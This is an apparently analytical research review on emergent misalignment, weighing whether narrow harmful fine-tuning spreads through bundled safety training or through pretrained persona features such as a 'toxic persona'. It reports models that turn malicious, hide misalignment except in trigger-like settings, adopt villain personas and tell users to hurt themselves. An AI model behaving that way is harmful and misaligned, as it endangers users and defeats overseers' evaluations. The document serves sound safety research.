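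The rows on diluted data give a reason to think the head-to-head comparison could have missed malice in the compliant models. Adding just 10% of helpful chat hid almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment from the standard questions, and the compliant models had trained on data that was 98% benign. They may have learned to be malicious only in situations that resemble the other 2%. Those situations are harmful requests, where a tester would record a harmful answer as compliance. To tell malice from compliance, researchers would have to ask an innocent question in a setting that resembles the harmful training examples, such as just after a harmful request. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test models fine-tuned for compliance, so this is only a possibility.

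The insecure-code models refused most harmful requests in ordinary chat, but they might refuse fewer when the request is framed as a programming task. The experiments with cues did not test this, because they measured malicious answers to innocent questions, not refusals.

Hidden misalignment is also hard to explain if all prohibitions form a single cluster. If fine-tuning had broken one mechanism behind every prohibition, the models should misbehave whether or not a prompt mentions fish or Python. They misbehave in only a few settings, so whatever supports their good behavior must still be largely intact. Dubiński's team suggests that models learn "conditional personas", different characters for different contexts. That fits better with forbidden behaviors being linked through the model's character than through refusal.

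### Which version of bundling survives

Betley's compliant models lost their refusals but mostly kept their good intentions, and his insecure-code models did roughly the reverse. This doesn't fit the strong version of the claim, in which refusals and good intentions are kept or lost together. Defending that version would require showing that cues from the training data reliably bring out the missing failure in each kind of model.

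It is still plausible that safety training ties only refusals together. Refusals of different harms may depend on a common decision to refuse, so that losing some weakens others, while malice has separate causes. Refusals and malice may also be linked more loosely through the assistant character, which would explain why damage to that character can produce bad advice, cruelty and some extra compliance. Refusal training would be only one of several things that shaped the character. This looser link would count as bundling only if post-training created or strengthened the connection between the assistant's good habits, because a model could already have learned from ordinary text that helpful people tend to be decent in other ways.

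## Base and safety-trained models given the same harmful training

The most direct test of the bundling view is to give the same narrow harmful training to a safety-trained model and to a version without safety training. If the view is right, the misbehavior should spread further in the safety-trained version.

Researchers have given harmful training to base models and helpful-only models, but they measured malicious or unethical answers rather than lost refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether refusals of different harms fail together.

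### A base model that answered everything in code

Betley and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model from Alibaba, and its post-trained version, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned several copies of each on insecure code and several on secure code.

After this training, the base copies answered everything with code, even a remark about feeling bored. The team therefore placed each of its usual questions inside an unfinished web application written with Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. The model had to fill in the text the application would show a user. The team tested the post-trained copies in the same way.

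This created a scoring problem. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a model might list several kind acts along with a command that wipes a computer's files. A judge model would rate that answer coherent and misaligned, even though the command only repeats what the model learned in training. The team therefore raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 out of 100. It then checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse than insecure code.

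The base copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, far more often than those trained on secure code. So neither the web-application format nor fine-tuning on code in general explains these answers. The insecure-code base copies also gave misaligned answers more often than post-trained copies given the same training. On this test, post-training appears to have reduced the spread of misalignment, the opposite of what the bundling view predicts.

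But Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because insecure code and misalignment can be hard to tell apart. One answer contained a script that makes a web page display "join my cult", which is both a classic security hole and a sinister message.

The judge's flagging of insecure code could easily distort the comparison. Suppose it flags 30% of the base model's answers and 20% of the post-trained model's. If a third of the base model's flagged answers are only insecure code, compared with a tenth of the other model's, the true rates are 20% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. The base copies had such a strong tendency to write code that this error may well have affected them more. The team says further work has to establish how well the difference holds up across models and contexts.

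A referee raised a similar objection before publication, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the article. The referee thought the Flask questions were too close to the training data to support a claim of emergent misalignment, and asked for tests on more base models. The team replied with examples in which one base copy told a bored user that they had a 66% chance of dying within the next 100 hours, and another told the user to go and hurt themselves. Neither answer is a coding flaw, so the reply is a good defense of the claim that base models can become misaligned, but it doesn't show that they become misaligned more often than post-trained ones.

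The team also told the referee that the results were enough to reject the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes the effect, but such training could still contribute to it. The Qwen comparison is a poor test of heavy safety training. Giordani, who studied the same pair of models, describes the post-trained one as aligned through supervised fine-tuning. A model given long rounds of refusal training might behave differently. The referee suggested varying the amount of safety training and measuring the effect of the insecure code at each level. The team pointed instead to its base-model results and to OpenAI's tests of helpful-only models.

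### Leaving out only the refusals

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o and a helpful-only GPT-4o on the same sets of bad answers, which covered insecure code and advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of advice had an obviously wrong version and a subtly wrong one. Both models already answered in normal prose, so the team could ask each the same 44 questions without wrapping them in code.

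The helpful-only model became highly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained one. The team concluded that safety training made no meaningful difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that refusal training causes malicious behavior to spread beyond the fine-tuning task, at least for GPT-4o and this kind of fine-tuning.

The helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned it on harmless text written by people, or on examples of cheating at coding tests, misalignment rose to as much as three times that level, but the bad answers stayed in the areas where the model had already been slightly misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code instead produced broad misalignment, in a pattern nearly identical to that of the safety-trained model. So the similarity between the two models after harmful fine-tuning isn't just the helpful-only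 model's original misalignment getting worse.

However, the helpful-only model had still learned the assistant character, which could link its good behaviors. The GPT-4o result is therefore evidence against refusal training as the source of the link, but not against the rest of post-training.

### Rewarding bad answers

The two versions did differ when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. A grading model rewarded both for inaccurate answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. Both became misaligned, but the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned.

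The team suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, both models learn from the same answers, but in reinforcement learning, each learns from its own. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a malicious answer once in 10 attempts and a safety-trained model once in 1,000. In 1,000 attempts, the grader could reward about 100 malicious answers from the first model but only one from the second. Safety training would then slow the spread of misalignment by making malicious answers rare at the start of reinforcement learning.

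This explanation is plausible but untested. The way Wang and colleagues chose which version of each model to evaluate may also have affected the result. Misalignment rose during training, but so did incoherence, so the team evaluated the last version of each model that was still mostly coherent. If the helpful-only model stayed coherent for longer, it would have received more harmful training before it was tested.

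The helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some domains, although it was often easier to talk out of those refusals than the original was. The comparison was therefore between more and less safety behavior, and a version with no refusals might have become even more misaligned. The helpful-only model became more misaligned than the original, which is evidence against bundling even if the leftover refusals mean that some of the link remained. If bundling were the cause, the model with less of that link should have become less misaligned.

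The written reasoning of these models is some evidence for the persona account. Before the training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, the models sometimes mentioned other characters, and the helpful-only version that was rewarded for insecure code described a "bad boy" persona. Refusal training doesn't seem necessary for a model to adopt such a persona. The reward was also a single number for each answer, so it carried much less information than a set of written examples. The team takes this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

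### Mixed results across model families

The Qwen experiment compared only one base model with its post-trained version, and GPT-4o and o3-mini both come from OpenAI. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested more widely, fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Their test uses 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and works for base models without any web application. One model completed this sentence by ending the friendship after training on secure code, and by tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

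Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers measured emergent misalignment by subtracting the average score of the copy trained on insecure code from that of the copy trained on secure code. A positive number means the insecure code made the model less aligned than the secure code did. They trained most models twice, with different random seeds. The table shows the open models they tested in both a base and a post-trained version. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

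| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 1.34, 2.29* | 3.06*, 4.42* |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.99, 2.06* | 0.33, −0.37* |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.34, 1.00* | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.22, 0.18 |

The DeepSeek result fits the bundling view. Training on insecure code did about twice as much extra damage to the post-trained version as to the base version, with average differences of 3.74 and 1.82. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama and in Qwen3, the base version was affected more, as in the Qwen experiment by Betley and colleagues. The small Llama hardly changed in either version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models are less closely matched, because the base model is version 3.1 and the post-trained one is version 3.3.

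These numbers are too noisy to settle the question. Each of the three larger base models showed a significant effect in only one of its two runs. DeepSeek's base version had a difference of 1.34 in its first run that was not significant, while a smaller difference of 1.02 in another large model was highly significant. DeepSeek's scores must have varied more or come from fewer usable completions, possibly because the researchers excluded some completions that were code.

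The timing may also have affected the DeepSeek result. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one in which insecure code had done no significant extra damage. For the post-trained version, that was step 8 of 40 in both runs. In the base version's second run, it was step 36, when the model had learned 98.5% of the coding task. So the base version was still at an early stage of becoming misaligned when training stopped, and longer training might have narrowed the difference. If so, post-training made the misalignment spread sooner but not necessarily further, which would be a weaker effect than the final scores suggest.

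Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 13 models the effect tended to increase with model size (correlation 0.67). Comparing base and post-trained versions of a small model may therefore mean comparing two effects that are both close to zero. The choice of data also has a large influence, since reckless medical advice lowered alignment scores in all 12 models trained on it. But medical advice is closer in subject to test questions about harm and safety, so that result is weaker evidence that misalignment spreads.

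Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code (correlation −0.60). They interpret this as a sign that the fine-tuning erodes existing alignment instead of creating something new. But a comparison in their appendix weakens that interpretation. Initial alignment did not predict the difference in alignment between copies fine-tuned on insecure code and copies fine-tuned on secure code (correlation −0.15, not significant). Well-aligned models apparently lost more after any fine-tuning on code, perhaps just because they had more alignment to lose.

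### Does a misaligned model go back to its base version?

To support his erosion account, Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the post-trained version, and a copy of the post-trained version fine-tuned on insecure code.

He first compared the probabilities that the models assign to a harmful answer, in which the assistant wishes it could kill humans who threaten it. The post-trained model gave this answer a much lower probability than the base and misaligned models, which gave it similar probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the post-trained model favored continuations such as "help", while the base and misaligned models also gave weight to "control" and "erase".

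This looks like a return to base behavior. If it is, the pattern should appear only on harmful text. In an appendix, Giordani repeated the measurement on nine sets of text, using 400 examples from each. He measured each text's log probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. For example, two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39. A value closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows the averages for two harmful sets and two harmless ones.

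| Text | Post-trained | Base | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
| Subtly toxic answers | −187.1 | −115.2 | −100.9 |
| Ordinary instructions and answers (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |
| True answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |

The post-trained model assigns lower probability to all of these texts than the other two models do, including the true and harmless answers. Its log probability is 37% further from zero than the base model's on toxic answers, but 80% further on true ones. Giordani acknowledges no significant difference between the harmful and harmless sets. The measurement therefore doesn't show that post-training suppressed harmful text in particular, or that the insecure code removed such suppression. The post-trained model may simply assign low probability to any text that isn't in its own phrasing.

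In eight of the nine sets, the misaligned model assigns the text a higher probability than the base model does. Its log probability was 14% closer to zero than the base model's on Alpaca, but only 4% closer on toxic answers. If the measure tracked malice, the gap should at least have been largest on toxic text.

Giordani also measured entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next token. On toxic answers, the average was 1.14 for the post-trained model, 1.48 for the base model and 1.25 for the misaligned model. By this measure, the misaligned model had moved toward its base version, but its entropy was still closer to the post-trained model's in all nine sets.

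Giordani's evidence from activations has a similar weakness. He took the difference between the average activations of the post-trained and base models on insecure code and called it the alignment direction. Along this direction, the misaligned model resembled the post-trained one in early layers and drifted toward the base model from about layer 30. But the direction includes everything that post-training changed, such as the chat format and the tone. The drift also appeared on harmless text. He takes this to mean that the erosion is general, but it could equally mean that the direction has little to do with harm. He didn't measure a copy fine-tuned on secure code, which would have shown whether training on harmless code causes the same drift.

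A projection can also hide new behavior. Suppose the base model's activations average (0, 0), the post-trained model's (10, 0) and the misaligned model's (6, 20). Along the line between the first two, the misaligned model is 40% of the way from the post-trained model back to the base model. The projection leaves out the 20 units it has moved in a direction that neither of the others uses.

Giordani found that training on insecure code and training on the same code requested for teaching change the weights in different, often opposite, directions. But before comparing these changes, he subtracted their average, which exaggerates any contrast. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. This seems to be a real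 concern, because Nadaf found that the two kinds of data produced mostly the same shift in a smaller Qwen model.

The last part of his case is the most relevant to bundling. For each of several sets of text, he used singular value decomposition to break the changes that post-training made to the final layer into a few main directions. The second direction for insecure code was very similar to the first for toxic answers, which he takes as evidence that the model suppresses both through one mechanism. For refusals of the same toxic requests, he found that the shared direction pointed the opposite way. But singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so the reversal means little. A similar direction therefore appears for insecure code, toxic answers and polite refusals. It could reflect some general feature of assistant replies, and he didn't test whether removing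 or adding it changes the model's behavior.

### Question-by-question comparisons

If fine-tuning only uncovers what the base model would have done, the questions that draw the most harmful answers from the misaligned model should also draw the most harmful answers from the base model. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and answers to chemistry questions. They asked each model the same questions 50 or 100 times and scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100.

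| Questions | Fine-tuned models compared | Share whose scores clearly differed from the base model's | Average correlation with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 questions from earlier work | 16 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 320 questions about harm | 7 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1,414 everyday questions | 5 | 60% | 0.30 |

On the two larger sets, most misaligned models scored differently from the base model. The smaller share in the first row is hard to interpret because 24 questions are too few to detect modest differences. Most of the correlations are real but weak. A correlation of 0.3 means the base model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores across questions.

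Even that 9% may not be inherited from the base model, because any two models will probably give worse answers to the more dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the misaligned models with a base model from a different family as a control, but they haven't yet done so. If the correlation were just as high, it would reflect the questions rather than a return to the model's own earlier behavior.

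The team also tested whether a model's state before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer harmfully afterward. It recorded the model's activations for each question, without any answer, and measured how strongly they pointed along 150 random directions. A simple statistical model used these measurements to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. Its predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness, whether the activations came from the base model or the post-trained model.

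So some of what determines where misalignment appears is already present before post-training. This fits the pretraining view better than the idea that post-training builds the link from nothing. But activations along random directions capture almost anything about a question, including its subject and length, so the result doesn't identify a concept of harm or a bad character. The rest of the variation must depend partly on the training data, because different kinds of bad data produced misalignment on different questions.

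These results make it unlikely that harmful fine-tuning simply returns a model to its base state. Fine-tuning may still weaken some of what post-training added, but it seems to put something else in its place. The weakening would be compatible with OpenAI's finding that features of the helpful assistant become less active.

### Changing pretraining instead

Another approach is to change what a model learns before post-training. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that tendencies toward alignment or misalignment formed during pretraining continue to influence a model's behavior. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that adding toxic text to pretraining data could make a model easier to detoxify later. This may be because a model has to represent toxicity clearly before later training can act on it.

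Both findings suggest that pretraining shapes how safety training works, which fits the idea that refusals attach to a concept of harm the model already has. But to test bundling, researchers need to vary the safety training and keep the pretraining fixed.

### The experiment still missing

Every comparison so far has at least one other difference that could explain the result. Base models may have seen assistant conversations, and even refusals, in their pretraining text. Harmful fine-tuning usually consists of user requests and assistant replies, so it teaches a base model part of what post-training would have. Base models also need special prompts. Betley and colleagues used a web application, and Zhang and colleagues wrote "Question" and "Answer" before the text. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen models, and the helpful-only models belong to OpenAI, so outsiders can't examine their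 training data.

A better experiment would compare several versions of one base model whose developers had kept assistant conversations out of its pretraining. One version would get ordinary instruction tuning without safety data, which Zhang and colleagues also call for. Others would get the same tuning plus small, medium or large amounts of training on refusals, as the *Nature* referee proposed. Another would get the same tuning plus an equal amount of extra training on something harmless, because more training of any kind might change how a model generalizes.

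Each version would then get the same narrow harmful training, and a separate copy would get matching good data. The good data is needed because ordinary fine-tuning can do damage too. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more. The effect of safety training on the spread would be

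E = (H_safe − C_safe) − (H_plain − C_plain)

where H is the rate of misaligned answers after harmful training, C is the rate after training on good data, "safe" is the version with refusal training and "plain" is the version without it. Suppose the safe version gives 24% misaligned answers after harmful training and 2% after good data, while the plain version gives 20% and 6%. Then E = 22 − 14 = 8 percentage points. A positive number would support bundling, zero would mean that refusal training makes no difference, and a negative number would mean that it protects the model.

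Researchers would need to compare the base model and the assistant at equal error on the harmful training data. The two may learn the data at different speeds, so after the same number of steps one could have learned much more of it. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as this error falls, and that different training schedules made little difference once the error was the same. Comparing the models at several error levels would show whether safety training changes how soon misalignment appears or how high it eventually rises.

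Most of the materials for this comparison already exist. The Allen Institute has published the safety datasets for Olmo 3 separately from the rest of its instruction data, so someone could repeat its post-training without them. They would have to start from a checkpoint saved before late pretraining mixed in instructions. The main obstacle is that the models are small, and training on insecure code rarely misaligns small models. Training on bad medical advice would be a stronger test, as long as the questions used to test the models afterward were unrelated to health or safety.

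Testing whether refusals are lost together requires a different comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a single stock refusal and another on varied refusals, as in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, but then remove each copy's refusals on only one topic. If the copy with the stock refusal lost more of its refusals on other topics, that would be direct evidence that the way developers teach refusals can tie them together.

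## Whether the shared features were already there after pretraining

Researchers can look for the internal features that produce emergent misalignment and ask when the model learned them, instead of comparing whole models. If those features formed during pretraining, safety training didn't create them, although it may have changed what they do.

### How OpenAI found the persona features

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o has internal concepts that connect insecure code with general malice, and that fine-tuning strengthens them. To find these concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They chose that text because they expected the features that matter most for generalization to form in pretraining.

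The team ran its 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and measured how much each feature's average activity rose. It averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases.

Next, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate feature and looked for malicious answers. For the most effective features, it then found the greatest steering strength that kept at least 90% of the answers coherent. Ten features stood out, and subtracting them from the misaligned models made those models less misaligned.

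The most effective feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's tests. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the model's misalignment score was still zero.

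But no single feature for evil explains emergent misalignment, since none of the features reproduced the full pattern of bad behavior in any fine-tuned model. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

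### What a feature from pretraining text can show

These features support the pretraining view because they correspond to text that a model is trained on long before it is trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance strengthened a feature for villains' speech. OpenAI later searched for features that had weakened and found ones associated with a helpful assistant, none of them labeled as refusal. Ordinary writing contains both villains and helpful advisers, so a link between forbidden behaviors that depends on these features could easily come from pretraining.

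However, the method favors this result, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text learns features useful for describing that text. It might miss a feature that post-training created, or represent it as a mixture of older features.

Post-training can also change the effects of a feature that formed in pretraining. Suppose that each unit of the toxic persona feature adds 3 points of criminal advice and 1 point of cruelty in a base model, but 3 points of each after post-training. Post-training would then have tripled the feature's effect on cruelty. Measuring this would require steering both the base model and the assistant with the same feature, and the published steering results are for post-trained GPT-4o. The helpful-only results make refusal training an unlikely cause of such a change, but the rest of post-training could still have caused it.

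### Following a trait through pretraining

The most direct evidence about timing comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which examined 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B saved throughout pretraining. The paper looked for persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor, the four it tested.

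A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to act evil, so the team had each checkpoint continue a text about someone called Alex. In one version Alex intended to cause harm, and in the other Alex was harmless. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations on the two filtered sets. The team then steered with this vector and scored how evil the output was.

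The first working evil vector appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints wrote too poorly for the method to work, so the vector may have formed even earlier. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished assistant. The early appearance largely answers the objection that base models may have picked up such structure from assistant-style training data, because Olmo's developers added instruction data only late in pretraining, though the early web data may still have contained some chatbot text.

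The early direction changed considerably later in pretraining, and its cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil vectors taken from the model before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. The evidence is therefore stronger that the features originate in pretraining than that an early vector keeps working.

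Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training changes only how strongly the model expresses a persona ("post-training only tunes its volume"). In Olmo 3, most of this change came from preference optimization, which weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. Instruction tuning weakened only the effect of the rudeness vector. Such changes could still tie bad traits together. If preference optimization suppresses several of them through one shared mechanism, harmful fine-tuning could release them together. The experiment doesn't test this, and it doesn't show that training on insecure code strengthens the evil vector.

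In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that one neuron in each of four Qwen3 base models already largely separates harmful from harmless prompts. However, those models' pretraining text may have included refusals.

### Removing a persona during fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning works by strengthening characters that the model already represents, it should fail when the model can't use those representations. Nadaf tested this in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described.

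He did this for four subjects, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of the difference for each. Each set of four directions defines a subspace, which contains every combination of them. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker in partly the same way across subjects.

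Nadaf then projected the persona subspace out of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, he added it to the original model, without any harmful fine-tuning. He repeated both tests with random directions as a control, matching the number of dimensions for removal and the size of the change for addition. After ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

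| Intervention | Misaligned answers, persona subspace | Misaligned answers, random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model, at the highest strength in the planned range | 45.4% | None |

The removal result is less impressive than the table suggests, because the model also stopped learning the bad advice itself. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0, so it may have avoided broad misalignment only because it never learned to give the bad advice. Nadaf says he can't tell whether the removal took out a structure for misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the random subspace may also have disturbed the model less, because that subspace had the same number of dimensions but not necessarily the same share of the model's activity.

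Adding the subspace avoids the first problem because it involves no fine-tuning. It shows that directions found in the model beforehand are enough to cause broad misalignment. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so something else also sustains it.

Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the subspace's overlap with the direction that separates the assistant from other characters, and misalignment still fell to zero. The overlap is considerable, so without this test, removing the subspace could have worked by damaging the helpful assistant.

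The experiment can't show when the subspace formed, because he extracted it from a post-trained model. He calls repeating the extraction on a base model, or on checkpoints from alignment training, "the highest-value measurement not made". The evil vectors in early Olmo checkpoints make it more plausible that the subspace formed during pretraining, but they come from a different model and a different method.

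### One bad character or several

Nadaf also found that three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. This may reflect a single character behind every case, or it may reflect the fact that all three datasets consist of people asking for advice.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found a different result for insecure code when it compared misalignment directions in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Insecure code often causes little misalignment in models of this size, so its direction may partly reflect a habit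 of writing code.

The format of the training data also matters. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, the resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that call for the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject.

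These results count against the idea that any bad training activates the same evil persona, which then shapes every answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* adds that a fine-tuned model becomes less evil on questions further from the fine-tuning data, whereas a model prompted to play an evil character does not. A defender of the persona account could reply that personas may be conditional, as Dubiński's team proposed, and appear only in some contexts.

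### Tracing features to web pages

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues asked what kinds of pretraining text the persona features correspond to. They first tested about 30 candidate features in each of four post-trained models, and about a fifth caused misalignment when strengthened. The most powerful, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The team labeled it "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" because it is active on attempts to put an assistant into an evil mode. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such effects in the three models with this comparison.

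The team then ran a million web documents through the models and, for each of 23 features, ranked the documents by the feature's average activation. The top documents were often about villains, manipulation and domination, and included pages about fictional characters. Other features responded to a sarcastic or mocking tone regardless of subject.

This shows what the features detect but not when they formed. A feature that responds to villains will be active on pages about villains whether pretraining or post-training created it. The models' pretraining data also isn't public, so the team used an open dataset instead.

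Training on these documents, which is a stronger test, mostly didn't cause misalignment. After training on versions that another model had cleaned up but not rewritten, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, in a run where 32% of its answers were incoherent. The results for the other two models were no stronger. Training on the raw documents often made the models write like web pages instead of answering.

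The team also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised Gemma 3's rate of misaligned answers to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. With questions and answers inspired by random documents, the misaligned rate was 4.0%. The subject matter therefore had an effect, but only when the examples looked like conversations with an assistant. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to the format or to the style of model-written text.

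Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role. A villainous answer in the assistant's voice implies that the assistant is a villain, which a web page about a villain doesn't. If this is right, the failure of the web documents is only weak evidence against an origin in pretraining. Post-training would also be part of the explanation, since it establishes the assistant role.

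### Why training prefers the broad solution

A general solution (bad advice on everything) can fit the training data better than a narrow one (bad advice only about medicine). Soligo and colleagues (2026, summarized by Zhang and colleagues) found that training also reaches the general solution much more easily. They judged this by efficiency, which is how much a small change to the weights lowers the training error, and stability, which is how well the error stays low when the weights are disturbed.

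Suppose two changes to a model both lower its error on bad medical advice by 1. The general change has a length of 2, so it reduces the error by 0.5 per unit of length, while the narrow change has a length of 4 and reduces it by 0.25 per unit. Training moves the weights in small steps that reduce error quickly, so it tends toward the general change. Suppose also that the same small disturbance raises the error by 0.1 for the general solution and by 0.4 for the narrow one. Random variation between batches of training examples would then push the model out of the narrow solution more easily.

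If the model learned a broad concept of bad behavior in pretraining, fine-tuning would only have to strengthen it, which would explain why the general solution is so efficient. But post-training could also have made that solution more efficient. Testing this would require fine-tuning a base model and its post-trained version on the same bad data, then comparing the general solution's advantage in efficiency and stability. If the advantage were equally large in both models, post-training would probably not be the cause.

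Free drift in a model's character doesn't seem to explain why the general route is easy. Nadaf looked for weight directions along which a loss stayed unusually flat, which would have allowed such drift, and found none. Along the weight directions he associates with the persona, the loss curved about seven times as sharply as along random ones. Small movements along them may have large effects, which would fit an efficient solution. However, he built these directions from models that were already misaligned, so this selection may account for some of the sharpness.

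Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule, which sets the size of training steps over time. None of the five schedules taught a model to give bad financial advice equally well with clearly less broad misalignment. The search was limited because a schedule doesn't change what the training rewards, and they tested only one model and one dataset.

### Characters that blur together

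Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, so that notions such as "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" begin to merge. They call this persona-model collapse. In the persona account, by contrast, the assistant moves toward a darker character while the model's other characters stay intact. Costa and Vicente say the shift and the collapse can happen at once.

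Researchers had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared the original models with copies fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale was 19% originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. All four models gave more extreme answers after insecure code than after secure code.

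Models also answered less consistently when they played the same character more than once. Across the four models, the measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of this instability comes from fine-tuning on code in general. The shift toward extreme answers is better evidence of an effect specific to harmful data, especially since GPT-4o showed it again on a personality questionnaire, where secure code didn't increase extreme answers.

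A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results well. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions about rating scales perfectly.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions carry the variation between them. Their measure is

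PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If two directions carry 4 units each, PR is 64/32 = 2. If one carries 7 and the other 1, PR is 64/50 = 1.28, because most of the variation now lies along one direction. Moving every character by the same amount toward villainy would leave PR unchanged.

In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower than in the original model after fine-tuning on insecure code, and about 3.5% lower after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a percentage point, and the comparison uses only one fine-tuning run per dataset. The effect is small, but it is evidence of a change in how the model represents characters.

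Collapse does not easily explain why the models turn malicious. A model that confuses its characters might become bland or erratic, but its cruelty would need a further cause. The damage is also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, almost all of the misaligned answers disappeared within 35 training steps of four examples each. So little training seems unlikely to restore a collapsed set of characters, although the team tested only the assistant's own answers, not the model's ability to play other characters.

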